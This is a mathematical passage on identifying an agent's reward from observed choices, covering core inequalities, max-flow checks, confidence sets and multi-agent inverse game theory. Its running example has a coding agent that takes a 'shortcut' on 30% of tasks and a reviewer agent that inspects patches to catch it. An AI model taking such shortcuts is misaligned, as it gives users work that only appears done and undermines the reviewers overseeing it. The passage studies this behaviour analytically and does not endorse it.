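If the reward is unrestricted and the agent anticipates its own behaviour correctly, the problem becomes simpler. This is again a derivation, and it assumes that the menus and shocks at one step carry no information about later steps. Treat $Q(s,a)$ as the unknown and apply the core test to it separately in each state. Every $Q$ that passes has a selection rule that reproduces the agent's behaviour. That rule determines the expected value $V(s)$ of each state, and

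$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

is a reward that fits. The ambiguity due to potential shaping remains because, as Rawat and Rust note, behaviour identifies only differences in $Q$.

This shortcut doesn't work for testing one particular reward, or for rewards that must satisfy a restriction such as depending only on the state. The developer then has to find state values and a selection rule that are consistent with each other and with the reward. A cruder option is to calculate the highest and lowest value each state could have under any menus the model allows, and keep every reward that passes for some values in between. The resulting set contains the true reward if the model is correct, but it is only an outer region, because this method doesn't require the same later behaviour to explain both the record and the state values.

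## Running the test: algorithms and sampling error

With $n$ actions, the core test has $2^n-2$ inequalities in each state, which is 6 for three actions and 1,048,574 for twenty. A developer would have to check all of them again for each candidate reward. The frequencies only estimate the agent's policy, because any record contains a limited number of tasks.

### Checking one candidate

Galichon and Henry describe several ways to avoid going through the whole list. One relies on a property of the capacity called submodularity. For any two sets of actions $A$ and $B$,

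$$\mathcal L(A\cup B)+\mathcal L(A\cap B)\ \le\ \mathcal L(A)+\mathcal L(B).$$

The capacity $\mathcal L$ is submodular, which means that adding an action to a large set raises the capacity by at most as much as adding it to a smaller set inside it. This is because the large set already covers at least as many of the tasks in which that action is possible. The frequency $\pi(K)$ is the sum of the frequencies of the actions in $K$, so the slack $\mathcal L(K)-\pi(K)$ is submodular too. A candidate passes if no set has negative slack. Since the empty set has zero slack, a candidate passes exactly when the smallest slack is zero.

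Algorithms can find the minimum of a submodular function without trying every set. *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* (Luo, Ponomarev and Wang, 2025) gives a worst-case running time that grows as the sixth power of the number of outcomes, whereas the number of inequalities doubles with each additional outcome.

A faster method treats matching prediction sets to actions as a network flow problem. Each prediction set supplies its probability to the actions it contains, and each action must receive its observed frequency. The candidate passes if a total of 1 can flow from the prediction sets to the actions, which standard maximum-flow software can check.

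In the hidden-menu model of the coding agent, the prediction set is {fix, shortcut} with probability $\theta$ and {fix, ask} with probability $1-\theta$. For $\theta=0.5$, the following flow reproduces the 60/30/10 record.

| Prediction set | Supply | To fix | To shortcut | To ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {fix, shortcut} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| {fix, ask} | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

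The test fails for $\theta=0.2$. The shortcut must receive 0.3, but {fix, shortcut} can supply only 0.2 and the other prediction set does not contain the shortcut, so at most 0.9 can flow through the network.

A successful check also produces a selection rule, which for $\theta=0.5$ is the one given earlier. A failed check shows which inequality the candidate violates. The shortfall in the flow equals the largest violation, as the transport cost does in Kantorovich's theorem, and is 0.1 for $\theta=0.2$. Henry and colleagues used the corresponding result for networks, the max-flow–min-cut theorem, to give a simpler proof that the inequalities describe the identified set when there are finitely many outcomes.

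Galichon and Henry compared the speed of the two methods in their market-entry game with nine outcomes and 14 prediction sets. On a laptop of the time, submodular minimisation tested about 1,000 candidates per second, and the flow check tested 100,000 in less than a second. But submodular minimisation also works in some games where players randomise and the flow check does not apply.

The computation needed for the flow check depends on how many different prediction sets can occur. With twenty actions and hidden menus of at least two, a prediction set leaves out only the worst action, so there are at most 20 prediction sets and the network is small. If every menu contains at least ten actions, there could be 167,960 prediction sets.

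### Dropping redundant inequalities

One can also shorten the list of inequalities. Galichon and Henry call a collection of sets core-determining if the inequalities for these sets imply all the others. According to Barseghyan and colleagues' theorem on hidden menus, the sets smaller than the smallest possible menu form such a collection. With 20 actions and at least two actions per menu, that leaves 20 inequalities.

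In the four-firm example, the viable firms are A and B in 40 towns, B and C in 20, and C and D in 40. Only four of the 14 inequalities are necessary: those for A, for D, for A and B together, and for C and D together. For example, no town has both A and D as viable firms, so the pair's capacity is the sum of their separate capacities, and the inequalities for A and for D imply the one for the pair, which is therefore redundant. Similarly, firm B alone has the same capacity as A and B together, 60 towns, so the inequality for A and B implies the one for B.

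Galichon and Henry prove that it is enough to check a small collection of sets when the model has a suitable order. This requires a ranking of the outcomes in which each prediction set is an unbroken run of neighbours, and a ranking of the latent variable's values such that neither end of the run moves down as the latent variable rises. The sets to check are then those that start at the bottom of the outcome ranking and those that end at the top. For $n$ outcomes there are $2n-2$ of these, or 38 for twenty outcomes. The four firms satisfy this condition when ranked alphabetically.

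The coding agent also satisfies it, with the actions ordered shortcut, fix, ask. As the drawback $u$ of the shortcut rises, the prediction set moves from {shortcut, fix} to {fix, ask}. The result leaves four inequalities. Two of them always hold because they concern pairs of actions with a capacity of 1. The other two are the limits on the shortcut and on asking that gave the interval from 0.3 to 0.9.

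Many models have no such order. Luo and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that finds the smallest core-determining class for any finite model. It represents the model as a graph that links each outcome to the prediction sets containing it. It then finds redundant inequalities by checking whether parts of the graph are connected. The inequality for A and D, for example, is redundant because no path joins the two firms through the prediction sets that contain either of them. Luo and colleagues prove that only two kinds of nontrivial redundancy exist, and both occur in the four-firm example.

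| Model | All inequalities | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|
| Four competing firms | 65,534 | 94 |
| Six competing firms | about $10^{19}$ | about $10^6$ |
| Four firms that benefit from each other's entry | 65,534 | 23,770 |
| One firm's decisions over ten periods | about $10^{616}$ | 3,070 |

The algorithm's running time is roughly proportional to the size of the class it finds, so it is fast when that class is small. But as the table shows, even the smallest class can be very large. In that case, running a flow check on each candidate may still be feasible.

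The smallest class depends only on which prediction sets can occur, not on their probabilities. In the coding example, the same two inequalities work for every $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1. A developer can therefore often compute the class once and reuse it for many candidates.

### Searching over rewards

All these methods test one candidate at a time, so a developer who wants the whole identified set has to decide which candidates to test. The simplest approach is to test a grid of possible values, but the number of points grows quickly with the number of parameters. Henry and colleagues estimate that a reasonably fine grid for five parameters has tens of billions of points. In their study of how families care for elderly parents, they added points mainly near the boundary of the set, and a laptop then needed a few hours for five parameters. For a model with twelve parameters, they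 used a computing cluster, where one node could test about 50 million points a day.

Reward functions can easily have more unknowns than this. With ten states and three actions, there are 30, so even a grid with two values for each has more than a billion points.

If the reward is unrestricted and the conditions given earlier for tasks with several steps hold, the developer can search over $Q$ in each state separately. Only differences in $Q$ between actions matter, so a state with three actions has two unknowns. Trying 100 values for each unknown requires 10,000 checks per state. Ten states therefore require 100,000 checks, which would take about a second at Galichon and Henry's speed.

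A developer may prefer to restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of three features: whether the tests pass, how many lines of code change and whether the agent interrupts the user. If each weight can take 100 values, there are a million candidates. But the search cannot find the true reward if that reward depends on something else.

This restriction also links the states, because the same weights determine $Q$ in all of them. For each candidate, the developer now has to solve a dynamic programme, computing the value of every action in every state, before working out the prediction sets and running the flow checks. Value iteration, the standard method, updates all the values repeatedly until they settle. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would take about 130 rounds for each of the million candidates to reduce the initial error by a factor of a million.

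In Luo and colleagues' ten-period model, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. Operating brings a fixed profit minus a cost that varies over time, and a firm that was inactive in the previous period also pays an entry cost. For each candidate profit and entry cost, the dynamic programme gives two thresholds, one for staying in the market and one for entering it. The model does not specify what determines whether the firm starts out active or inactive, so each sequence of costs allows two trajectories. The list of 3,070 inequalities is the same for every candidate, even though the thresholds change.

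If the probabilities of the prediction sets have no simple formula, the developer can simulate them. Henry and colleagues drew 1,000 values of the latent variables, found the equilibria for each, and counted how often each combination occurred. A simulated probability of 0.3 then has a standard error of about 0.014. They stored the draws, so the same ones can be used for every candidate. Differences between candidates then do not come from the simulation.

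A wider set that is quick to compute can narrow the search for the sharp set. For Walmart and Kmart, Koh first used only the upper bounds on single outcomes. With the size of the shock common to both chains held fixed, these bounds define a convex set of payoff parameters, so Koh could find its limits by convex optimisation instead of a grid search. This took 112 seconds for nine parameters. Approximating the sharp set took 14,061 seconds of computing time, even though Koh searched only the region left by the first step.

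### Grouping trajectories and texts

The number of inequalities also depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole trajectory of ten steps, with three possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 outcomes. With texts, the number is so large that almost every text in a record occurs only once, so its frequency reveals very little. The developer therefore has to sort trajectories or texts into a few groups, as with the categories "fix", "shortcut" and "ask" for the coding agent's output.

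Applying the core test to groups keeps only the inequalities for sets made up of whole groups. These are some of the original inequalities, so any reward that passes the full test also passes the grouped one. But some rewards may pass only the grouped test, so the resulting set is an outer region.

How much the set widens depends on the grouping. Suppose the developer records only whether the coding agent asked the user. The 10% of tasks in which it asked still imply $\theta\le 0.9$, but the lower limit disappears, so every $\theta$ from 0 to 0.9 fits. If the developer instead records only whether the agent took the shortcut, every $\theta$ from 0.3 to 1 fits.

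Grouping outcomes does not weaken the test if each prediction set contains either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. Any part of a group then has the same capacity as the whole group, so the inequality for the whole group implies the one for the part. This can happen when an agent is indifferent between different wordings of the same question.

Luo and colleagues use a similar idea in a game with two types of firm and six identical firms of each type. If one combination of entrants is an equilibrium, so is any other with the same number of each type. Counting the entrants of each type therefore reduces 4,096 outcomes to 49. The smallest core-determining class then has only 35 or 344 inequalities, depending on how the types compete.

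A grouped test is guaranteed never to reject a reward that fits the full record only if the developer sorts the outcomes correctly. If a classifier mistakes 5% of fixes for shortcuts, the observed share of shortcuts rises from 30% to 33%. The lower limit on $\theta$ then rises to 0.33 and may exclude the true value.

### Sampling error

Suppose the 60/30/10 record comes from 100 tasks. Treating the observed frequencies as the true ones gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.9, but an interval computed this way can miss the true value. If $\theta$ is really 0.3 and the agent takes the shortcut whenever it ranks second, then in about 45% of such records shortcuts will make up more than 30% of the choices, and the interval will exclude 0.3.

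A confidence set allows for this error. The core test needs only lower limits on the frequencies of the shortcut and of asking. With 100 tasks, their standard errors are about 0.046 and 0.03. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from each frequency gives limits of 0.21 and 0.04. The test then requires $\theta\ge 0.21$ and $1-\theta\ge 0.04$, which widens the interval for $\theta$ to about 0.21 to 0.96. Under the normal approximation, each limit is too high in 2.5% of records, so both are correct in at least 95%.

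| Tasks in the record | 95% confidence set for the interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.21 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.29 to 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 to 0.90 |

Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this one never shrinks to a point. After a thousand tasks, most of its width comes from not knowing the selection rule, so collecting more tasks of the same kind would barely narrow it.

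These confidence sets cover the entire identified set in 95% of records. A developer may only want to cover the true value of $\theta$ in 95% of records, which is easier. If the identified set is wide, the true value can be near one end but not both, so only one limit is likely to exclude it. Each limit can then be wrong in 5% of records, and subtracting 1.645 standard errors is enough. With 100 tasks, this gives 0.22 to 0.95. This isn't safe if the identified set might be very narrow, because the true value could then be close to both ends.

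The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 batches of five near-identical bugs, and the agent does the same thing throughout each batch. The developer then has only 20 independent observations, and exact binomial limits give an interval of about 0.12 to 0.99.

### Many inequalities at once

With more actions and states, sampling error can affect many inequalities at once. Econometricians call these inequalities moment inequalities because each one concerns an average, here the share of tasks in which the agent takes an action from some set. A typical method tests each candidate reward function separately. It measures how far the sample violates each inequality, in standard errors, and rejects the candidate if the largest violation exceeds a critical value. The candidates it does not reject form the confidence set.

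The critical value has to rise with the number of inequalities, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of inequalities. At the 5% level, a candidate with 1,048,574 inequalities would fail only if some violation exceeded about 5.3 standard errors. With the 38 inequalities of an ordered model, the threshold would be 3.0. Dropping redundant inequalities can therefore make the confidence set narrower as well as easier to compute. However, Luo and colleagues caution that inequalities which are redundant when the frequencies are known might still improve a test in a finite sample.

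Bonferroni's correction is often too cautious, because it treats every inequality as if the true frequencies only just satisfied it. An inequality that they satisfy by a wide margin will almost never cause a false alarm. More refined methods ignore inequalities that the sample appears to satisfy by a wide margin, but the researcher has to decide how wide the margin must be.

Testing each candidate in this way repeats the statistical work for every point in the search, and usually aims to cover only the true value. Henry and colleagues instead account for sampling error once, before the search begins. For every set of outcomes, they compute an upper limit on its true frequency. In large samples, all these limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They can then check each candidate against the limits without further statistics. When the limits hold, the resulting region covers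 the whole identified set.

Henry and colleagues find the limits with a bootstrap, which draws many artificial records from the observed frequencies to see how much those frequencies can vary by chance. Suppose one artificial record of 100 tasks has 55 fixes, 36 shortcuts and 9 questions. Compared with the original, fixes fell by 5 and questions by 1, so the largest fall for any set of actions is 6, for fixes and questions together. Adding up the individual falls gives this number without searching through all the sets. For 95% confidence, they discard the 5% of artificial records with the largest falls. The limit for each set is its observed frequency plus its largest fall in the remaining records.

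A test of the method used a simulated game in which two partners choose how much to invest. With 1,000 observations, regions designed to cover the identified set 90% of the time covered it at least 96% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. With 100 observations, coverage could fall below the target. When the partners always chose the equilibrium with the highest total investment, regions designed for 99% coverage reached only 94% in one case.

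Kaido and Zhang (2025), in *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, offer a test that is valid in samples of any size. They split the record in half, estimate the parameter from one half, and compare how well the estimate and the candidate explain the other half. The comparison is a likelihood ratio, which normally requires each parameter value to predict a single distribution. Here each value allows many distributions, one for every selection rule, so they use a pair that is as hard as possible to tell apart. They then swap the two halves, average the ratios, and reject the candidate if the average exceeds a fixed number (20 for a test at the 5% level).

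Their test also allows the selection rule to differ from one observation to the next. Most other methods restrict such differences, for example by assuming that all outcomes come from the same distribution. In Kaido and Zhang's example, some insurance buyers find their options on an online platform while others rely on an insurance agent's recommendations. Similarly, a coding agent might consider different actions after its instructions change halfway through the record. But splitting the record and using a fixed threshold make the test less likely to reject wrong candidates.

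In a task with several steps, the developer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too, which introduces further error into the capacities. A cautious developer can keep every reward that passes for at least one plausible set of transition probabilities, but this requires another search. The confidence levels also depend on the behavioural model being correct. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that a wrong model can make the identified set misleadingly narrow or even empty, and that standard confidence sets may then have coverage far below their stated level.

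## When several agents interact

Suppose a second agent reviews the coding agent's patches in tasks where the coding agent doesn't ask its user. A shortcut is worth 1 to the coding agent if the reviewer misses it and 0 if the reviewer catches it. A fix is worth $f$, which is below 1 because it takes effort. An inspection lowers the reviewer's reward by 0.3 and catches any shortcut, which raises that reward by 1. The coding agent would always take the shortcut if the reviewer never inspected, which would make inspecting worthwhile, and would always fix the bug if the reviewer always inspected, which would make inspecting a waste. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents randomise. The coding agent takes the shortcut 30% of the time, which gives the reviewer the same expected reward whether or not it inspects. The reviewer inspects a share $1-f$ of the patches, which gives the coding agent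 the same expected reward from a fix as from a shortcut.

The coding agent's 30% shortcut rate therefore depends on the reviewer's payoffs, and the reviewer's inspection rate depends on the coding agent's payoffs. An observer who assumed softmax choice and ignored the reviewer would conclude that a fix is worth $0.85\lambda$ more than a shortcut, and would expect more fixes if fixing became easier. In equilibrium, however, the share of fixes would stay at 70%, and the reviewer would inspect less often.

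Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the earlier formulas still apply. But the reward in that process is an average over what the others do, so a record can show how well an action does against their usual behaviour, but not against each of their possible actions.

### One observed equilibrium

In a Markov game, several agents act at the same time, and each agent's reward and the next state depend on the joint action. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the feasible reward set to such games. They began with a Nash equilibrium in which every agent always takes the same action in a given state. For joint actions $\mathbf a$ in which all agents other than $i$ take their observed actions, the rewards of agent $i$ have the form

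$$R^i(s,\mathbf a)=V^i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^i(s')\mid s,\mathbf a\big]-\zeta^i(s,\mathbf a)\,\mathbf 1\{a^i\text{ is not agent } i\text{'s observed action}\},$$

where $\zeta^i\ge 0$ and $\mathbb E$ is the average over the next state $s'$. This is Metelli and colleagues' formula for a single agent, with the others' behaviour treated as part of the environment. If any other agent departs from its observed action, the reward can be any number, because it plays no part in whether agent $i$ gains by deviating alone. (The formula as Freihaut and Ramponi print it would fix these rewards too, but their own example treats them as free.) With three agents and three actions each, the data constrain only 3 of the 27 rewards that each agent has in a state.

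Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. The observer sees both hunt stag. The table gives the payoffs of the first and second hunter in the true game and in two other games that fit this observation.

| Choices | True game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
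| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, each hunter wants to do what the other does, so both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. In the first alternative, stag is always the better choice, so that equilibrium disappears. The second alternative has equilibria in which the hunters do different things. If the second hunter switched to hare for good, the first would switch too in the true game but would keep hunting stag in either alternative.

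Even an observer who knew the true payoffs could not tell which equilibrium the hunters would play next time. This uncertainty matters less for a single agent, because all optimal policies have the same value, but in the stag hunt one equilibrium gives each hunter 3 and the other gives 1. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge a recovered policy by the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This measure is zero for every equilibrium, including the one in which the hunters choose hare.

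Freihaut and Ramponi also propose a stricter definition of feasibility, under which every equilibrium of the true game must remain an equilibrium. This excludes both alternatives, since neither has an equilibrium in which both hunters hunt hare. The true game also has an equilibrium in which each hunter picks stag a quarter of the time. To preserve it, a reward function must make the advantage of stag when the other hunts stag three times the advantage of hare when the other hunts hare. The definition is hard to use, though. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games. The observed behaviour may also show only one equilibrium, so the observer would have to learn the others from another source.

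### What entropy regularisation costs

Freihaut and Ramponi's main proposal is to assume that each agent also gets a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of its policy. Each agent then follows a softmax policy that responds to the others' softmax policies. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. With two agents, whose policies are $\mu$ and $\nu$, the first agent's rewards satisfy

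$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

Cao and colleagues' softmax formula applies here once the reward and transitions are averaged over the second agent's actions. It then determines the averaged reward up to potential shaping, but not the separate reward for each of the second agent's actions.

In the stag hunt, the assumption does exclude the two alternatives. Freihaut and Ramponi let the hunters have different amounts of randomness, which correspond to temperatures of 2 and 1. The first then hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let $g$ be the advantage of stag when the other hunter hunts stag, and $h$ the advantage of hare when the other hunts hare. The observer obtains

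$$0.89\,g-0.11\,h=2\log\frac{0.78}{0.22},\qquad 0.78\,g-0.22\,h=\log\frac{0.89}{0.11},$$

which gives $g\approx 3$ and $h\approx 1$, as in the true game. But the observer had to know both temperatures and to assume that the hunters have the same payoffs. Without the second assumption, each hunter has its own $g$ and $h$ and only one equation to determine them. If the temperatures were equal, the hunters would behave alike and the two equations would be the same.

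The assumption is supposed to leave only one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi cite earlier work for this and do not prove it, and a short calculation shows that it does not hold in every game. In the true stag hunt with a temperature of 0.25 for both hunters, each hunts stag with a probability $x$ that solves $x=1/(1+e^{-(4x-1)/0.25})$. This has three solutions, at about 3%, 13% and almost 100%. The game has a single equilibrium only if the hunters' choices are noisier, with a temperature above about 0.28.

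The formula for the rewards is valid in any of these equilibria because it uses the observed policies. Predictions for a changed game, however, require a unique equilibrium.

Softmax choice also gives every action a positive probability, so it cannot describe hunters who always choose stag. When some actions are rare, the estimates become unreliable. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples is proportional to $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the lowest probability of any action, so halving $\Delta$ makes the bound 16 times larger.

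Freihaut and Ramponi can determine an agent's rewards up to a constant if they also assume that the game is zero-sum and that the reward is a sum of two terms, each depending on one agent's action. The second assumption means that the other agent's action cannot change which action has the higher immediate reward. The agents then affect each other's choices only through the transitions, which rules out games such as the stag hunt. Econometricians faced the same trade-off when they ruled out multiple equilibria in entry games by assuming that one firm had no effect on the other.

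### Rare actions and approximate equilibria

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, asked how many observations it takes to estimate the whole set of payoffs in a game with two players, one step and $n$ actions each. The players use fixed mixed strategies $x$ and $y$, which give the probability of each action, and the observer sees only the actions. The entries of the payoff matrices $A$ and $B$ lie between −1 and 1. Barbara and colleagues work with losses, but in terms of rewards the matrices are feasible if no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by switching to another action:

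$$(Ay)_i\le x^\top Ay+\alpha,\qquad (x^\top B)_j\le x^\top By+\alpha\qquad\text{for all } i,j.$$

When $\alpha=0$, the strategies are an exact Nash equilibrium. Once the strategies are known, the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the payoffs, so it is easy to check whether candidate payoffs satisfy them.

For exact equilibria, as for a single agent, a tiny change in behaviour can make the set of fitting rewards jump. Consider a two-player game with two actions each, where the second player always chooses the first column. Let $d$ be the first player's reward for the second row minus the reward for the first, in that column. If the first player always chooses the second row, every $d\ge 0$ fits. If the first player chooses the first row with probability $\pi$, however small, only $d=0$ fits. These two payoff sets are a distance of 1 apart, but the observer may need a very large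 number of rounds to see the first row even once. Barbara and colleagues prove that, as a result, no finite number of observations is enough for all games, whatever method the observer uses.

The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player ever takes has a probability of at least some known $\pi_{\min}$. The number of observations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability $1-\delta$ is then of the order of

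$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of samples needed to see every action at least once, and the second is the number needed to estimate the frequencies. With $\pi_{\min}=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is about 3,000.

A tolerance $\alpha>0$ also removes the jump. In the two-by-two game, a player who always chooses the second row is within $\alpha$ of the best response if $d\ge-\alpha$. A player who chooses the first row with probability $\pi$ loses $\pi d$ on average when $d$ is positive, so the condition is

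$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-\pi}\ \le\ d\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\pi=0.05$, the upper limit is 4, which excludes nothing because $d$ cannot exceed 2. The lower limit is −0.21 instead of −0.2, so the rare action hardly changes the set.

The tolerance helps less when it is small. With $\alpha=0.1$, a first row that the player chooses 5% of the time still excludes nothing, but at 6.5% the upper limit falls to 1.54. The observer must therefore tell apart two frequencies that are close together. Barbara and colleagues show that the required number of observations is of the order of

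$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\alpha}$$

when $\epsilon$ is small, so halving the tolerance doubles it. A rough argument explains this rate. The error in the payoffs is the error in certain action frequencies divided by $\alpha$. The actions concerned have a total probability of at most about $\alpha/2$, and after $m$ observations the frequency of such a rare event is off by roughly $\sqrt{\alpha/m}$. The error in the payoffs is therefore about $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$.

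The rates are the same for zero-sum games and for games in general. No method can improve on them by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves them, in which the observer counts how often each player took each action and keeps all payoffs that satisfy the inequalities for the observed frequencies. Barbara and colleagues note that an observer who believes the players are in exact equilibrium can still choose a positive $\alpha$ to get stable estimates. The larger set that results still contains the true payoffs.

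### Mixed strategies and the core test

Barbara and colleagues assume that the players use the same strategies in every round. In the econometric setting, however, a latent variable such as the firms' costs changes from market to market, and a record mixes many equilibria. The core test can handle such a record if all the equilibria are in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomises. But the game between the coding agent and the reviewer, for example, has no pure equilibrium, so its prediction set would be empty under that restriction.

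With mixed strategies, the prediction set contains probability distributions over outcomes, and the observed outcome is a random draw from one of them. The most probability that a set of outcomes $A$ can receive becomes

$$\mathcal L(A\mid\theta)=\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\max_{\sigma\in G(\epsilon;\theta)}\sigma(A)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma$ is the distribution that one equilibrium gives. The observed frequencies must still satisfy $P(A)\le\mathcal L(A\mid\theta)$ for every $A$. The harder question is whether this is enough.

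Galichon and Henry state that it is enough for games with a regular core, a condition they take from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games. The condition requires the largest probability that any equilibrium gives to $A$ to be a submodular function of $A$. They show that a game meets the condition if it has several equilibria and only one of them is properly mixed.

A simple version of their game between two siblings suggests that the condition is not sufficient. This counterexample is a new, unpublished calculation. Suppose a sibling who takes part in the family's decision gains 2 if the other stays out and loses 1 if the other also takes part. In each of the two pure equilibria, one sibling takes part alone. In the mixed equilibrium, each takes part with probability 2/3, so both take part with probability 4/9 and neither with probability 1/9. The game has a regular core, and the capacities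 are as follows.

| Set of outcomes | Capacity | Frequency in an invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Both take part | 4/9 | 0.40 |
| Neither takes part | 1/9 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 5/9 | 0.40 |
| Any set in which one sibling may take part alone | 1 | at most 1 |

The record satisfies every inequality, but no selection rule can produce it. Both siblings take part only when a family plays the mixed equilibrium, so for both to take part in 40% of families, 90% of families must play it. In 10% of families, neither sibling would then take part, but the record contains no such family. The inequalities don't rule this out because they limit the frequencies of "both" and "neither" separately, while the mixed equilibrium always produces them in a ratio of four to one.

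The core test is therefore safe with mixed strategies in the sense that it never rejects a correct parameter, but it may keep some that the model excludes. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models With Convex Moment Predictions*, gave an exact test. A parameter fits if the observed distribution lies in the convex set of distributions that selection rules can produce. Equivalently, for every way of giving each outcome a score $f$,

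$$\mathbb E_P[f(Y)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_\nu\Big[\max_{\sigma\in G(\epsilon;\theta)}\mathbb E_\sigma[f(Y)]\Big].$$

The core inequalities are the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. They imply the inequalities for all other scores when agents play pure strategies, because the best score in a prediction set is then the score of a single outcome. This argument fails for mixed strategies, where the best score is an average over outcomes. In the sibling game, suppose "both" scores 1, "neither" scores −4 and the other outcomes score 0. The average score is then 0.4 in the invented record but 0 in every equilibrium, so the record does not fit equilibrium play.

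The researcher does not have to try all of the infinitely many ways to assign scores. Galichon and Henry note that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is a convex function of the scores, and that doubling every score doubles the difference. The researcher can therefore fix the score of one outcome at 1, minimise over the other scores, and repeat with that score at −1. The parameter fits if neither minimum is negative. Standard convex optimisation software can find both minima for any finite game whose equilibria the researcher can compute.

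The same difficulty arises for a single agent with a limit on its average loss. Suppose the coding agent may lose at most 0.1 per task on average, and a candidate reward implies that a shortcut loses 0.2 compared with a fix and asking loses 0.8. Shortcuts could then make up at most 50% of its choices, questions at most 12.5%, and the two together at most 50%. The 60/30/10 record satisfies all three bounds, but its average loss is $0.3\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8=0.14$, so the candidate fails. The policies within the loss limit form a convex set that is smaller than the core of its capacity. Here the observer needs only one extra inequality, for the average loss itself.

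### Correlated behaviour and inverse game theory

Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, whereas in a correlated equilibrium they follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by deviating from it. Molinari notes that the convex-set method also covers this case if the set of correlated equilibria replaces the set of Nash equilibria.

Computer scientists study similar questions as inverse game theory. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) predict the behaviour of players with unknown payoffs without choosing a payoff function in advance. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel cost. The players' regret is the most that any of them could gain on average by a systematic change, such as turning left whenever signalled to turn right. A prediction is acceptable if, under every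 possible set of weights, its regret is no higher than that of the observed behaviour. If a prediction fails this test, then under some weights the players would have preferred what they actually did.

The requirement involves infinitely many weights, but Waugh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a finite list of linear constraints on the prediction. Many predictions usually satisfy these constraints, so Waugh and colleagues choose the most random one, which has the best worst-case log-loss. Predicting behaviour in a new game with the same features requires the further assumption that payoffs giving low regret in the old game also give low regret in the new one.

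Freihaut and Ramponi report that Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) found efficient algorithms for computing payoffs that explain an observed equilibrium when the game has a known, compact structure, but showed that the problem is NP-hard when the structure is unknown. Their algorithms are for a relative of correlated equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) developed an efficient method in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*. It treats the search as a contest in which one side chooses payoff parameters to make the observed strategies stable and the other looks for profitable deviations.

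Goktas and colleagues point out that the payoffs that explain a given equilibrium can form a convex set even when the equilibria of a given game do not. Each player's gain from deviating is linear in the payoffs if the strategies are known, but if the strategies are unknown, it includes products of the players' strategies. Finding payoffs for an observed equilibrium can therefore be easy even though finding an equilibrium for known payoffs is hard. The core test and its convex version have to solve the harder problem, because they need all the equilibria for every value of the latent variable. The inverse methods avoid it by assuming that the observer has seen the equilibrium strategies themselves.

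### How much the rivals' behaviour must vary

An observer who sees an agent face different opponents can separate payoffs that are averaged together when it faces only one. Suppose entering a market is worth 4 to a firm when its rival stays out and 0 when the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, entry is worth 2 on average, and the firm behaves exactly as if entry were always worth 2. If the firm then faces a rival that enters a quarter of the time, the average rises to 3 if the payoff depends on the rival, but stays at 2 if entry is always worth 2.

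Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, worked out how much variation of this kind is needed when the game has several steps. The observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks that make choices vary, and the firm's payoffs are the same throughout. There are $M$ states and $B$ possible actions, or combinations of actions, by the rivals. If the payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, determining them up to one constant requires at least two sets of transition probabilities and at least

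$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a suitable choice of policies and transitions, these minimum numbers are also enough.

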